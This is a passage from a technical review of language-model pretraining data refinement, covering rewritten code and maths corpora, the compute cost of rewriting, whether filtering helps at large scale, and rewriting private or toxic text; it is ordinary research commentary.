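| Linted files after both rewrites (SwallowCode) | 54.0 | 48.1 |

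The abstract reports a gain of 17.0 points over the Python files in Stack-Edu, a code collection filtered by a method like FineWeb-Edu's. That gain is not measured against the text that the team rewrote, but the choice of baseline makes almost no difference here because Stack-Edu scored about the same as unfiltered code.

Of the 17.1-point difference between unfiltered code and SwallowCode, filtering accounts for 2.6 points and rewriting for 14.5. Filtering's contribution is uncertain because scores within a run often moved by a point or more between checkpoints. When Fujii and colleagues applied the first rewrite to unfiltered code, the model scored 46.5, which was 2.1 points lower than when they filtered the code first. Using the 70-billion-parameter model to grade the files instead of rewriting them added nothing on HumanEval and 0.9 points on HumanEval+, although it took about four-fifths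 as much computing as the first rewrite.

### Better code or a better match to the test?

Fujii and colleagues argue that the gains come from better data and not from distillation, which means training one model on another's output to pass on its abilities. They reason that SwallowCode contains only code, with no instructions or replies. The trained model is therefore unlikely to have learned to follow instructions, but it could still have learned better programming from the 70-billion-parameter model. The second rewrite makes this more plausible because its prompt called for efficient algorithms and for replacing anything too simple with "more educational and useful code". The average file grew from 548 tokens to 835.

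The first rewrite seems to work in another way. When half the Python came from filtered files and half from their rewritten versions, the model scored only 41.2 on HumanEval after about 4 billion tokens of rewritten code. The model trained on rewritten code alone had already reached 41.3 after about 1.6 billion tokens of it. If the gain came from knowledge that builds up with each rewritten file, the mixed run should have scored well above that. More likely, a model completes code in the style of the code it has read, and half the Python in the mixed run was still untidy. Rewritten web text, by contrast, usually works better with originals mixed in.

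The new style may directly raise scores on HumanEval. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a docstring, and the model has to write the rest. The first rewrite adds docstrings throughout the corpus, which makes the training files look more like the test. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, the same rewrite lowered the score by about 10 points. MBPP's tests call functions by unconventional names such as `is_Power_Of_Two`, and the trained model changed the names to fit the style guide, so the calls failed. Fujii and colleagues reasonably call this a fault in the benchmark and left MBPP out of their other comparisons. But the drop also shows that a change of style can move a score substantially in either direction without any change in programming ability.

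A shorter experiment with another model, Qwen2-7B, showed a smaller but still large advantage for SwallowCode. After 20 billion tokens of continued pretraining, the model scored 49.6 on HumanEval with SwallowCode and 39.3 with Stack-Edu. The comparison doesn't include Qwen2-7B's score before this training, so SwallowCode may have improved the model's programming or only preserved an ability that the Stack-Edu mixture reduced.

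### Rewriting mathematical text

SwallowMath is a rewritten version of FineMath-4+, a mathematical web corpus that a quality classifier had already filtered. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct removed page headers, dates and privacy notices, restored missing context, and rewrote the answers as concise step-by-step solutions. Fujii and colleagues again trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50 billion tokens, of which only 2.4 billion were mathematics. Replacing FineMath-4+ with SwallowMath raised accuracy from 52.9% to 65.4% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and from 24.0% to 31.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

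A single prompt covered both removing clutter and improving solutions, so the experiment can't separate their benefits. The ProX results suggest that removing clutter and unsuitable pages can raise scores on mathematical tests by several points, but OpenWebMath, which ProX cleaned, was probably a messier corpus. The SwallowMath prompt also included an instruction to add calculation steps where an answer lacked them. In those cases, the smaller model was learning from solutions that the 70-billion-parameter model had worked out.

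Most of the gain came early. After 10 billion training tokens, about half a billion of them mathematics, the lead was already 9.2 points on GSM8K and 7.2 on MATH. It grew by only 3.2 and 0.4 points over the remaining 40 billion. Such a quick gain suggests that the model learned how to set out solutions more than it learned new mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B had presumably already been trained on plenty of school mathematics, and the rewritten text may have taught it to write out each step, which makes mistakes less likely.

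The rewriting model might also have seen the test questions during training and reproduced them. Fujii and colleagues searched both corpora for exact matches and very similar documents and found none, though this search would miss a question the model had thoroughly reworded. They also tested the mathematics models on GSM-Plus, which appeared after the rewriting model's knowledge cutoff. The score rose from 35.8 to 46.5, nearly as large a gain as on GSM8K. This evidence is useful but not fully independent, because GSM-Plus consists of altered GSM8K questions, so a model that had learned the originals would have some advantage.

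### A strong rewriting model and a small gain

*BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026) adapted Gemma 3 to Chichewa and to Māori, an Indigenous language of New Zealand. Both languages have little text online. GPT-5 rewrote the available web text, with instructions to treat each page as a draft, correct the language, improve the order of ideas and elaborate on the topic. Each rewrite had to be 100% to 140% of the original length and could not add unrelated facts.

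A test on Chichewa with the 4-billion-parameter Gemma added each kind of text in turn. The scores are averages over 12 benchmarks in Chichewa and 13 in English:

| Continued pretraining text | Chichewa | English |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.95 | 65.17 |
| Raw Chichewa | 48.77 | 64.58 |
| Rewritten Chichewa | 49.44 | 65.24 |
| Rewritten Chichewa and rewritten English | 49.60 | 65.37 |
| The same, plus English text translated into Chichewa | 51.82 | 65.29 |

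Training on raw Chichewa text raised the score by 8.8 points, and rewriting the text added only 0.7. The gain from rewriting is uncertain because the model that used the rewritten text probably trained on more tokens. The models trained for four epochs, and the rewritten text was meant to be at least as long as the original. Adding translated text raised the score by another 2.2 points, which suggests that a language with so little writing online benefits more from new text than from rewriting existing text.

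For Māori, Zamir and colleagues trained only on the complete mixture. The 4-billion-parameter model's average rose from 36.07 to 47.72, but without a run on raw Māori text, we can't tell how much of the gain came from rewriting.

The individual Chichewa scores show little sign that GPT-5 passed on facts. On a general knowledge test, the model trained on rewritten text scored 52.5 and the one trained on raw text scored 54.0, a difference of six questions. The model trained on rewritten text also did slightly worse on reading comprehension, but it did better on translation into Chichewa and on most common-sense tests, as one would expect if GPT-5 had mainly corrected the language.

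The way the benchmarks were translated may also have affected the result. Professional translators prepared the knowledge, reading and translation tests, and software translated the rest. Rewriting raised scores on the nine machine-translated tests by an average of 1.1 points and lowered scores on the four human-translated tests by an average of 0.3. This may be because Chichewa written by GPT-5 resembles machine-translated Chichewa more closely than ordinary writing does, but the two groups test different abilities, which could also explain the difference.

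### How much comes from the rewriting model?

GPT-5 was by far the strongest of the three rewriting models but produced the smallest gain, so a stronger rewriting model doesn't necessarily lead to a larger gain. GPT-5's command of Chichewa may have been limited, and its prompt allowed less new content than the second SwallowCode prompt.

Experiments that trained models from scratch also suggest that rewriting can help without a much stronger model. Niklaus and colleagues found no consistent benefit from using rewriting models larger than 1 billion parameters. They also tested Cosmopedia, a collection of text that the much larger Mixtral model wrote on given topics instead of rewriting existing pages. It scored 10.33, below even the unrewritten FineWeb-HQ at 11.82, which suggests that a large model's knowledge isn't enough to make good training text. Roberts and colleagues showed that rewriting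 can help even when the rewriting model is the same size as the trained model and has learned almost entirely from the same corpus. They also describe an earlier study that used no outside rewriting model. Its researchers trained a model on the pretraining corpus to generate new documents, and a 3-billion-parameter model still improved when trained on them.

These results make it unlikely that knowledge transfer explains every gain from rewriting, but they are weaker evidence about code and mathematics, where the gains were largest. School mathematics was an exception in the tests by Niklaus and colleagues, because its scores kept rising as the rewriting model got larger. The rewriting model's ability may not matter for tidying a paragraph, but it does matter for writing a correct solution or a faster algorithm.

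Repeating the SwallowCode experiment with the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B as the rewriting model would directly test whether the 14.5-point gain came mostly from the new form of the code, in which case most of it would remain, or from the 70-billion-parameter model that did the original rewriting. Fujii and colleagues deliberately avoided training models that were already strong at code and mathematics, because they expected only marginal gains there. Both issues matter most to developers of the most capable models, who have no stronger model to do the rewriting and may see much less improvement than Llama-3.1-8B did.

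## Does refinement still pay as compute grows?

In most of the comparisons so far, both runs used the same number of training tokens, which leaves out two drawbacks of refinement. Refinement uses compute that could have gone to more training, and it usually discards text that a longer run might have used. As models and training runs grow, the extra compute tends to matter less and the discarded text more.

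### The break-even point

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOPs. Reading or writing text with a model takes only about 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, because the model's parameters aren't updated. Reading a corpus with a refining model as large as the model being trained therefore takes about a third as much compute as one training pass over the same text.

Suppose the refining model has n parameters, reads R tokens and writes W tokens. It uses 2n(R + W) FLOPs, and the same compute would pay for this many extra training tokens:

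2n(R + W) / 6N = n(R + W) / 3N

The compute used to refine text could instead train the model on extra tokens of raw text. Refinement breaks even if the model trained on raw text needs exactly that many extra tokens to match the model trained on refined text. If it needs more, refinement saves compute.

For ProX, W is close to zero because the programs are so short, but the second refining model rereads the pages that the first one keeps. Each refining model has 0.3 billion parameters. The first reads 60 billion raw tokens and the second reads the remaining 19 billion or so, so refining takes 2 × 0.3 billion × 79 billion, or 4.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Zhou and colleagues put it at about 5 × 10¹⁹. That is enough compute to train a model with 0.7 billion parameters on 12 billion more tokens, or one with 1.7 billion on 5 billion more. They trained each model on about 26 billion tokens, so refining added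 nearly half to the smaller model's training compute and about a fifth to the larger model's.

To test whether refining saved compute overall, the ProX paper compared models at points in training where their benchmark scores were about equal. At 0.7 billion parameters, ProX needed 6.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs in total, including refining, and raw text needed 6.7 × 10¹⁹. At 1.7 billion parameters, ProX needed 58% as much compute as raw text. These comparisons are rough, because benchmark averages move by several tenths of a point between checkpoints, and a small change in score can correspond to billions of training tokens.

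The comparison may also overstate the compute ProX needs. At 0.7 billion parameters, subtracting the compute used for refining leaves about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs for training, enough for roughly 3 billion tokens. Refining had produced about 14 billion, so most of the refined text was unused when the scores matched. A team that wanted only that score could have refined much less text.

However, refining can easily use more than a third as much compute as training, because the refining model usually processes far more text than it keeps. In one experiment, the refining models had 0.7 billion parameters, the same as the model being trained. By the formula, refining took about 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, as much as the 26-billion-token training run. In practice it took 192 hours on an A100, an older AI chip.

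Besides pretraining the refining model's base, the published figure excludes fine-tuning, which Zhou and colleagues treat as negligible, and labelling by Llama-3-70B. If the 51,000 labelled pages averaged 1,217 tokens, as the corpus does, reading each page twice, once for each score, would take about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. That is a third of the compute used for refining, before counting the example programs. But the labelling is done only once, and Zhou and colleagues used the same refining models on several corpora.

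### The price of rewriting

Rewriting takes more compute because the model has to write a whole new page. Niklaus and colleagues compared the compute reported for several rewritten datasets. REWIRE, which used a 70-billion-parameter model, took about 352,000 H100 GPU-hours to produce 400 billion tokens. FinePhrase, which used the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, took about 14,700 GPU-hours to produce 486 billion, or about 30 times as many tokens per GPU-hour. The comparison is approximate because the teams used different hardware set-ups and software.

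FLOP counts understate how much GPU time rewriting takes. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second, so REWIRE's 352,000 GPU-hours could in theory have supplied 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. If the model read about as much text as it wrote, the formula gives 1.1 × 10²³ FLOPs, less than a tenth of that maximum, whereas large training runs often reach around 40%. A model writes one token at a time, and the chip spends much of that time moving parameters from memory instead of calculating. GPU-hours are therefore a better measure of the computing resources that rewriting uses.

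REWIRE is even more expensive per useful token, because Nguyen and colleagues kept only the best-scoring 10% of rewrites. The 400 billion tokens appear to be the output before this filtering, which would leave about 40 billion for training. The table estimates how many GPU-hours of rewriting each dataset needs for every GPU-hour of training on the rewritten text, assuming that training runs at 40% of maximum speed and uses each token once:

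| Size of trained model | REWIRE | FinePhrase |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 300 | 1 |
| 70 billion | 30 | 0.1 |
| 405 billion | 5 | 0.02 |

Nguyen and colleagues argue that developers can spread the compute used for rewriting over several models and more epochs. This is true, and four epochs would divide every figure in the table by four. But a larger corpus doesn't help, because the compute needed for rewriting grows with the amount of text. Rewriting takes less compute relative to training when the trained model is larger or each rewritten token is used more.

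The compute needed for rewriting is hard to justify for a single small model. At the reported speed, rewriting the 345-billion-token pool behind Nguyen and colleagues' largest experiment would take about 300,000 GPU-hours, while training their 7-billion-parameter model would take about 4,000. Rewriting raised the model's score by 2.5 points, but a team with that much compute could have trained a far larger model instead.

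In tests by Niklaus and colleagues, rewriting took at least 192 GPU-hours, while training the 1.2-billion-parameter test model took only about 100 by the same estimate. Their experiments show that rewritten text improves a model at equal training tokens, but not that rewriting beats longer training for a model of that size. For a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, rewriting with a small model takes so little compute relative to training that a modest gain would justify it. Rewriting with models of 12 or 27 billion parameters took 5 to 10 times as much GPU time as with the small ones, without consistently improving the results.

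### When filtering removes too much

In May 2026, Mohri and colleagues tested whether filtering still helps when compute is plentiful and text is scarce. They define the value of a corpus as the lowest loss that any model can reach by training on it, with no limit on the model's size or the length of training. This differs from all three fair tests described earlier because the two runs don't have to match in tokens or compute.

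They couldn't train on all of Common Crawl, so they drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens and applied the filters to each sample. This kept the filtered and unfiltered corpora in the same proportion as in the full crawl. They compared five filters on the smallest sample:

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common English words, such as "the" and "of" | 50.4% |
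| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Pages that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass these three tests and similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-baseline | RefinedWeb pages that also pass deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

Mohri and colleagues trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters, each for many different lengths of time. They often repeated the text and adjusted weight decay to limit the harm from doing so.

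Unfiltered text gave the worst results when compute was low and the best when it was high enough. The smallest model still did better with four of the five filters than with unfiltered text after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes through the unfiltered sample. For models with 330 million parameters or more, unfiltered text eventually gave the best results, and larger models needed less training to reach that point.

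DCLM-baseline's small size may have put it at a disadvantage, since 2.1% of 670 million tokens is only 14 million. Mohri and colleagues repeated the test with 100 million DCLM-baseline tokens, more than the RefinedWeb version of the sample contained. Training on the unfiltered text still gave better results when the model was large enough and trained for long enough.

They also added deliberately bad text, in one test using extra Common Crawl pages with the words on each page shuffled. At 330 million parameters, all but one of the models trained on the original sample plus shuffled pages overtook the model trained on the sample alone after about 11 billion training tokens. The remaining model, trained on eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text, had not caught up by 100 billion tokens, though its loss was still falling.

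The shuffled pages helped partly because they were new. By 11 billion tokens, the model trained without them had seen its text about 16 times. Shuffled pages also keep related words close together, such as "Paris" and "France" on a page about France. The benefit disappeared for the first word of a document, where the model can't yet tell whether the page is shuffled. Random strings of letters, which contain no information about language, did some harm to small models but much less to large ones.

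### Why bad text may do little harm

Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can learn to recognise different kinds of text and treat them separately, while a small model lacks the capacity to do so. But a model can't separate false statements from true ones if they otherwise look the same.

They describe this with a simple formula. Suppose a model answers a question by drawing on similar examples in its training text, and a share p of those examples support the right answer. A filter keeps a fraction t of the right examples and a fraction w of the wrong ones. The model's probability of giving the right answer after filtering is then:

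pt / (pt + (1 − p)w)

With t = 0.8 and w = 0.2, filtering raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.8, but raises a probability of 0.9 only to 0.97. Filtering therefore helps little if most of the text is already right, and it does harm if it removes a larger share of the right examples than of the wrong ones. A strict filter could do this on an obscure subject by removing nearly every page that has the answer.

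To see how common false statements are, one study searched Common Crawl for pages related to MMLU questions and used a language model to judge them. On medical genetics, it found an average of 2.8 pages supporting the right answer and 0.23 contradicting it. The imbalance was greater in the three other subjects checked. All four are academic subjects, and the results could be much worse for health advice or politics.

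### From small samples to all of Common Crawl

The next question is how much compute the full crawl would need before unfiltered text wins. Mohri and colleagues compared unfiltered text with RefinedWeb on samples of different sizes. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the approximate crossing points were:

| Unfiltered sample | Passes before it beats RefinedWeb | Total training tokens |
|---|---|---|
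| 670 million tokens | 1 | 0.7 billion |
| 2 billion | 3 | 6 billion |
| 10 billion | 10 | 100 billion |

A sample 15 times as large therefore needed about 150 times as much training. An 80-million-parameter model showed no crossing on the 10-billion-token sample. Larger models needed fewer passes, so the researchers had to decide how model size would grow with the corpus.

They tried assuming either 600 training tokens per parameter or four passes through the unfiltered text. Under each assumption, they found the sample size at which unfiltered text would just win for each model size, then fitted a curve relating sample size to compute. Both curves reach about 10³⁰ FLOPs at 240 trillion tokens, the size of the Common Crawl collection they used.

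The largest training run the paper cites used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. The crossing point, at about 10³⁰ FLOPs, would take about 2,000 times as much compute. The paper also cites a forecast that training runs will reach 10²⁹ FLOPs by 2030, which is still only a tenth of that amount.

The two curves correspond to the same compute but very different models. At 600 tokens per parameter, 10³⁰ FLOPs would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters on roughly 40 passes through the crawl. With four passes, the same compute would train a model with about 170 trillion parameters. No one is likely to plan a run like either of these soon.

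The prediction also extrapolates to a run around 500 million times as large as the team's longest runs, which took two or three days on eight chips and could have used at most about 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The points fit the curves closely, but they all come from samples of 10 billion tokens or less, and a small change in slope could move the prediction by several powers of ten.

Mohri and colleagues point out other limits. They tested only models in which every parameter processes every token, and did not fine-tune them afterwards. Their small samples contain few duplicate pages, unlike the full crawl. They also expect filtering to remain important whenever compute is the bottleneck.

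*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* tested hand-written rules and simple classifiers, but not language-model raters, program-based cleaning or rewriting. Its result is therefore weaker evidence about language-model refinement than its title might suggest. A more accurate rater might discard less of the useful text, and line edits discard little text of any kind.

The "unfiltered" data also includes a lot of good writing. The English filter alone removed 72% of the tokens, presumably including well-written pages in other languages. Those pages evidently helped the models predict English, so part of the result reflects the value of multilingual text. The team also relied mainly on validation loss, and earlier evidence showed that filters can improve benchmark scores while making loss worse. On three easy benchmarks, the trends looked roughly the same as for loss, but the scores were much noisier.

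### Repeating the filtered text

Fang and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They compared DCLM-baseline with RefinedWeb, the corpus it was filtered from, which is about ten times as large. With the same total training, ten passes through DCLM-baseline beat one pass through RefinedWeb. This held at every compute budget they tested, up to a 12.6-billion-parameter model trained on 252 billion tokens, as long as they increased weight decay for the repeated text.

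Repetition still had a cost. These are the largest model's scores with different amounts of unique DCLM-baseline text, averaged over 22 tasks on a scale where guessing gives 0:

| Unique tokens | Passes | Normal weight decay | Doubled weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 252 billion | 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 |
| 126 billion | 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 |
| 50 billion | 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 |
| 25 billion | 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 |

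Having a tenth as much text lowered the best score by 2.7 points. With normal weight decay, it would have lowered the score by 6.1 points, enough to make strict filtering look like a mistake. At this scale, a filter that discards nine-tenths of a corpus improves the result if the better text raises the score by more than 2.7 points, and the text in DCLM-baseline evidently did.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Fang and colleagues gave the larger corpus only one pass, while Mohri and colleagues repeated both corpora until further passes stopped helping. Both found that increasing model size shifts the advantage toward the larger corpus. When Fang and colleagues used a larger model without adding training tokens, they could repeat DCLM-baseline fewer times before RefinedWeb did better. They predicted that, when text is much scarcer than compute, repeating RefinedWeb a few times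 would probably beat repeating DCLM-baseline many times.

Collecting more web pages delays the problem only somewhat, because large crawls contain many copies. In one version of DCLM-baseline, 33% of the documents were near duplicates, compared with 83% in a version built from 20 times as many crawl files. By that count, the larger version held only about five times as many distinct documents. A developer may therefore be repeating text many times without meaning to.

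Repeating every document equally is also wasteful. Fang and colleagues started with 280 billion tokens of DCLM-baseline, including its duplicates, and selected 138 billion to train a 7-billion-parameter model. The model scored 34.1 when trained on a random selection that preserved the pattern of duplicates. It scored 40.4 when the selection kept as many different documents as possible, and 41.2 when it kept up to five copies of the best documents but fewer of the others. A developer can therefore use a quality score to set how often each document appears, not just whether to keep it.

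A team can also save its best text for the end of training. Fang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models in which DCLM-baseline made up 10% or 20% of the text. Using it only at the end worked about as well as mixing it in throughout, so a team can start training on loosely filtered text while a slower refining process is still running.

### Scaling curves from 2,000 models

Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, looked at filtering, deduplication and rewriting together. They built QualityPajama, a set of 23 versions of Common Crawl text, and trained more than 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters. For each version, they fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts validation loss from model size N and training tokens D:

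loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

The first term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the second is the loss due to limited training text. E is the loss that remains however large the model and the training text become. A and B set the size of the first two terms, while α and β determine how quickly they shrink.

Ardalani and colleagues found that refining the text changed every part of the formula. Its effect was therefore not equivalent to an increase in D, as it would be if refining only made each token more valuable. Versions with a higher β, on which models improve faster with more text, usually also had a higher B, which makes those models worse at the start. The curves for different versions often cross as a result, so the best text for a small run may not be the best for a large one. The best balance between model size and training tokens also changed, so a test at one fixed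 model size may favour one version of the corpus.

Their rewriting results show how this works. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model converted web pages into questions and answers, and the researchers mixed these with ordinary web text in different proportions. Putting two sizes of training run into their published formulas gives these losses:

| Share of rewritten text | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens |
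|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 1.80 |
| 33% | 4.0 | 1.66 |
| 67% | 3.6 | 1.72 |
| All | 3.9 | 1.71 |

The second size matches Llama 3.1, one of the largest models with published details, and is far larger than anything the team trained. As the run grows, the best share of rewritten text falls from 67% to 33%, and its advantage in loss over ordinary text shrinks from 1.2 to 0.14. Lowering the loss from 1.80 to 1.66 is still useful at that scale, because each further reduction takes an enormous amount of compute. But the predicted loss floors are almost identical, at 1.42 for ordinary text and 1.41 for the 33% mixture, so the formulas predict that the benefit would nearly vanish in a large enough run.

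The results for deduplication are harder to believe. Ardalani and colleagues report that removing exact copies, which left 83% of the text, made training 100 times more compute-efficient, and that also removing near copies raised the figure to 300 times. These figures depend on the fitted floors, which were 0.50 before deduplication and 0.05 after exact copies were removed. In their appendix, they treat a floor below 0.1 as a sign that the fit has failed, and report that this happened in 59% of the cases they checked.

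Some of the other fitted values look wrong too. One filter's curve predicts a loss of about 10 for a model of unlimited size trained on 10 billion tokens, which is close to the 11.8 expected from guessing uniformly over the vocabulary. A more stable fitting method produced the same general trends, so the finding that the curves cross is more reliable than any particular estimate of the savings. The rewriting formulas are also more trustworthy than the filtering ones because they ranked the datasets more consistently across validation texts.

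Fang and colleagues found that removing near duplicates from all of DCLM-baseline before drawing a training sample lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 44.4 to 41.7. Pages with many copies tended to be better than average in that filtered corpus, and deduplication removed the extra copies that made random sampling favour them. After ten passes over the training text, a larger model scored slightly higher on the deduplicated version, at 49.5 against 49.0. Deduplication seems to matter more when a run will repeat its text anyway.

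### Where the three studies agree

In all three studies, the value of a filter depended on the training run as well as on the text. Mohri and colleagues found that the best dataset changed with model size and training length, and the curves that Ardalani and colleagues fitted cross as runs grow. Fang and colleagues saw no such change, since ten passes through the filtered text won at every compute budget they tested. But how many times they could repeat that text before the larger corpus did better depended on the balance between model size and training tokens.

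Mohri et al. and Fang et al. also found that filtering helps when compute is limited and fresh text is plentiful. But Ardalani et al. found no improvement from keeping only pages with a high score for incoming links.

The three studies differ in how fully they test the harm from discarding text. QualityPajama started with 3 trillion tokens so that even the strictest filter left enough for training without repetition. This isolates the effect of text quality but excludes any harm from having too little text. Fang and colleagues repeated the filtered text and found that, with suitable weight decay, filtering was still worthwhile for up to about ten passes. When they left too little unique text for the size of the model, the filtered corpus could do worse than a single pass through RefinedWeb. Mohri and colleagues repeated both the filtered and unfiltered corpora, and for large enough models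 the harm from discarding text eventually exceeded the benefit for every filter they tried.

A developer can therefore decide how strictly to filter by estimating how many times the planned run would repeat the refined text. At one or two passes, discarding poor text does little harm. At five to ten, strict filtering can still work better with suitable weight decay, but a looser cut-off is worth testing. Beyond ten, the evidence increasingly favours keeping more text.

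Continued pretraining could reach this point much sooner than general pretraining, because specialised corpora are small. Mohri and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model needed about ten passes through 10 billion unfiltered tokens to reach it, and the mathematical and Portuguese corpora in earlier experiments were roughly that size. A larger model would need fewer passes. Filtering did well in the earlier experiments, but they used only one to three passes, and the gain may not last over ten or more. The comparison is loose, because Mohri and colleagues trained from scratch on raw web text, while most specialised corpora have already been through some filtering.

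Rewriting may change whether refinement pays, because it supplies more text to train on. Mohri and colleagues suggest two possibilities. If poor pages contain information that good pages lack, rewriting the good ones would only delay the point at which unfiltered text gives better results. If poor pages help mainly by stopping the model from memorising the good ones, rewritten text might prevent memorisation better, and unfiltered text might never overtake it. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with rewritten text, continuing until both the refined and the unfiltered runs stop improving.

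## Can private or toxic text be rewritten so that it is safe to train on?

A language model can remove most of the private details and insults from a text and keep much of its useful content, but some private information may remain. The main experiments fine-tune existing models on rewritten text, so they don't show the effects of pretraining on it.

Models can memorise private details and repeat them. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) collected 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the pretraining text of Pythia, a family of open models. When they gave the 6.9-billion-parameter version the words that came before each one, it reproduced 13.6% of them exactly. The smallest version they tested, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7%. The pretraining text came from public sources, and emails and private chats would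 contain far more personal information.

### Changing only what has to change

Google DeepMind's method for making such text usable is Generative Data Refinement (GDR), which Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Refinement*, define as a search for the smallest sufficient change. Let h(x) be a test that equals 1 if document x meets a stated condition, such as containing no private details, and 0 if it doesn't. Let Δ(x, y) measure the distance between two versions of a document. For each document xᵢ in a dataset, GDR seeks a process g that generates a version yᵢ with

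h(yᵢ) = 1 and Δ(xᵢ, yᵢ) as small as possible.

The new versions together form the refined dataset. Suppose a customer writes: "My name is Lena Brandt and my boiler shows fault E7. The pressure gauge reads 0.4. My customer number is 58213306." If Δ counts the words that change, the options are:

| Version | h | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the message as it is | 0 | 0 |
| Replace the name and customer number with invented ones | 1 | 3 |
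| Blank out every name, code and number | 1 | 5 |
| Delete the message | 1 | 21 |

The second version is best because it removes the private details and keeps the fault code and pressure reading, which could help a model learn about boilers.

In practice, Jiang and colleagues use a prompt instead of calculating Δ or comparing possible versions. For personal identifiers, they prompt the model to replace each private string with an obviously fake one of the same length, and to leave the text unchanged if it contains nothing private.

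### Telling a passport number from a measurement

The first test used more than 20,000 sentences covering 108 categories of personal information, such as passport numbers, driving licence numbers and passwords. Software generated strings in the correct format, and Gemini Pro 1.5, a large Google model from 2024, wrote sentences to contain them. Most of the strings were numbers, and each number also appeared without hyphens in a harmless sentence. For example, a payment card number also appeared as the count of pen strokes in an artwork.

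Jiang and colleagues compared Gemini's rewriting with a commercial detection service that relies mostly on hand-written patterns. They measured recall, the share of private strings that a method catches. For numbers only, they also measured precision, the share of flagged or rewritten strings that are private.

| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial detector | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| GDR with Gemini Pro 1.5 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

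At these rates, GDR would replace 99 of every 100 private numbers and about 25 of every 100 harmless ones. The detector would flag about 53 of the private numbers and 49 of the harmless ones, which is barely better than guessing.

The test suited GDR, though. Only the surrounding words distinguish a private number from a harmless one that looks the same, and a pattern-based detector makes little use of them. Gemini's prompt also included a warning about scientific measurements, statistics and mathematical facts, the same kinds of harmless number that the researchers had put in the test. GDR's lead is large enough that it would probably hold in a fairer test, but the exact figures may not apply to real documents.

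A recall of 0.99 also leaves many secrets in a large corpus. If the original contained 100 million private strings, a million would remain.

Smaller models had similar recall to Gemini Pro 1.5 but much lower precision, so they rewrote more harmless numbers. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised recall further. When every example contained private information, precision fell beyond two examples for Gemini Pro 1.5 and beyond eight for the much smaller Gemini Flash 8B. Making half the examples harmless fixed this. Fine-tuning worked better still. After training on 10,000 generated sentences, Flash 8B beat Gemini Pro 1.5 on both recall and precision. The training and test sentences came from very similar processes, so a team would still need to check the small model on the kind of text the team works with before using it to save compute.

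### False alarms in computer code

Jiang and colleagues then applied GDR to 1.2 million lines of code from 479 public projects, in which human experts had marked the lines that contained private information. The commercial detector flagged most of the projects that the experts had marked, but also many that they considered clean, so dropping every flagged project would lose a lot of usable code. The detector was also bad at finding the exact lines to fix. GDR agreed with the experts on individual lines much more often, so it could repair a file instead of discarding it.

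Many of GDR's false alarms were harmless, such as replacing one placeholder with another. In some cases it found private information that the experts had missed. Other false alarms damaged the code. One line passed a variable called `upass` to a function that scrambles passwords:

```
HashCode hashO = HASH_FUNCTION.hashString(upass, Charsets.UTF_8);
```

GDR changed `upass` to `abcdef`, a variable that presumably doesn't exist, although the prompt told the model never to replace variable names. Software that checks code without running it can catch this mistake. It would probably miss another one, in which GDR replaced the details a program was supposed to log with the fixed text "12345", because the code still looks valid.

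An edit can agree with the experts and still be wrong. One of the published successes changes the `PublicKeyToken` of a software library. That token is public, and programs use it to identify the correct version, so changing it breaks the reference without protecting anyone. Jiang and colleagues didn't train a model on the rewritten code, so the effect of these errors on a model's programming ability is unknown.

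### What a model learns after redaction or rewriting

To test whether the rewritten text was still useful, the team generated records for 10,000 imaginary companies. Each record named the current chief executive, whose name counted as public, and the next one, whose name counted as private. The team turned the records into questions and answers, then fine-tuned one copy of a small Gemini model on the raw version, one on a version redacted with the commercial detector, and one on a version rewritten with GDR.

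| Training text | Public questions answered correctly | Private questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 32% | 26% |
| Redacted | 0% | 0% |
| Rewritten | 25% | 0% |

Rewriting preserved about three-quarters of the model's ability to answer questions about public facts and removed its ability to answer questions about private ones. Redaction removed both abilities because the detector deleted people's names whether or not the names were private.

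The comparison gave GDR a major advantage. Its prompt included the rule that the current chief executive was public knowledge and anything about the next one was private, while the detector had no such instruction. Developers cleaning millions of real emails would rarely have a rule this clear. The experiment shows that a model can follow a stated privacy rule, but it doesn't show that a model can work out what the people in a document would want kept private.

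GDR also replaced the private names with believable ones, changing Samuel Chen to Isabella Rodriguez in one record. A model trained on that record learns a false name for the next chief executive, not that the name is private, yet its answer still passes the privacy test. This does no harm when the company is imaginary, but in a real corpus an invented name could belong to a real person. Obvious placeholders avoid that problem, though they make the text less natural.

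### Removing abuse from 4chan messages

Jiang and colleagues tested GDR on toxic text from /pol/, a 4chan political discussion board notorious for racist and sexist posts. They took one message and a reply from each of 100,000 discussions. They used Gemini Pro 1.5 to list any true facts in each pair, turn those facts into questions and answers, and rewrite the messages in neutral language, aiming to keep their informal tone.

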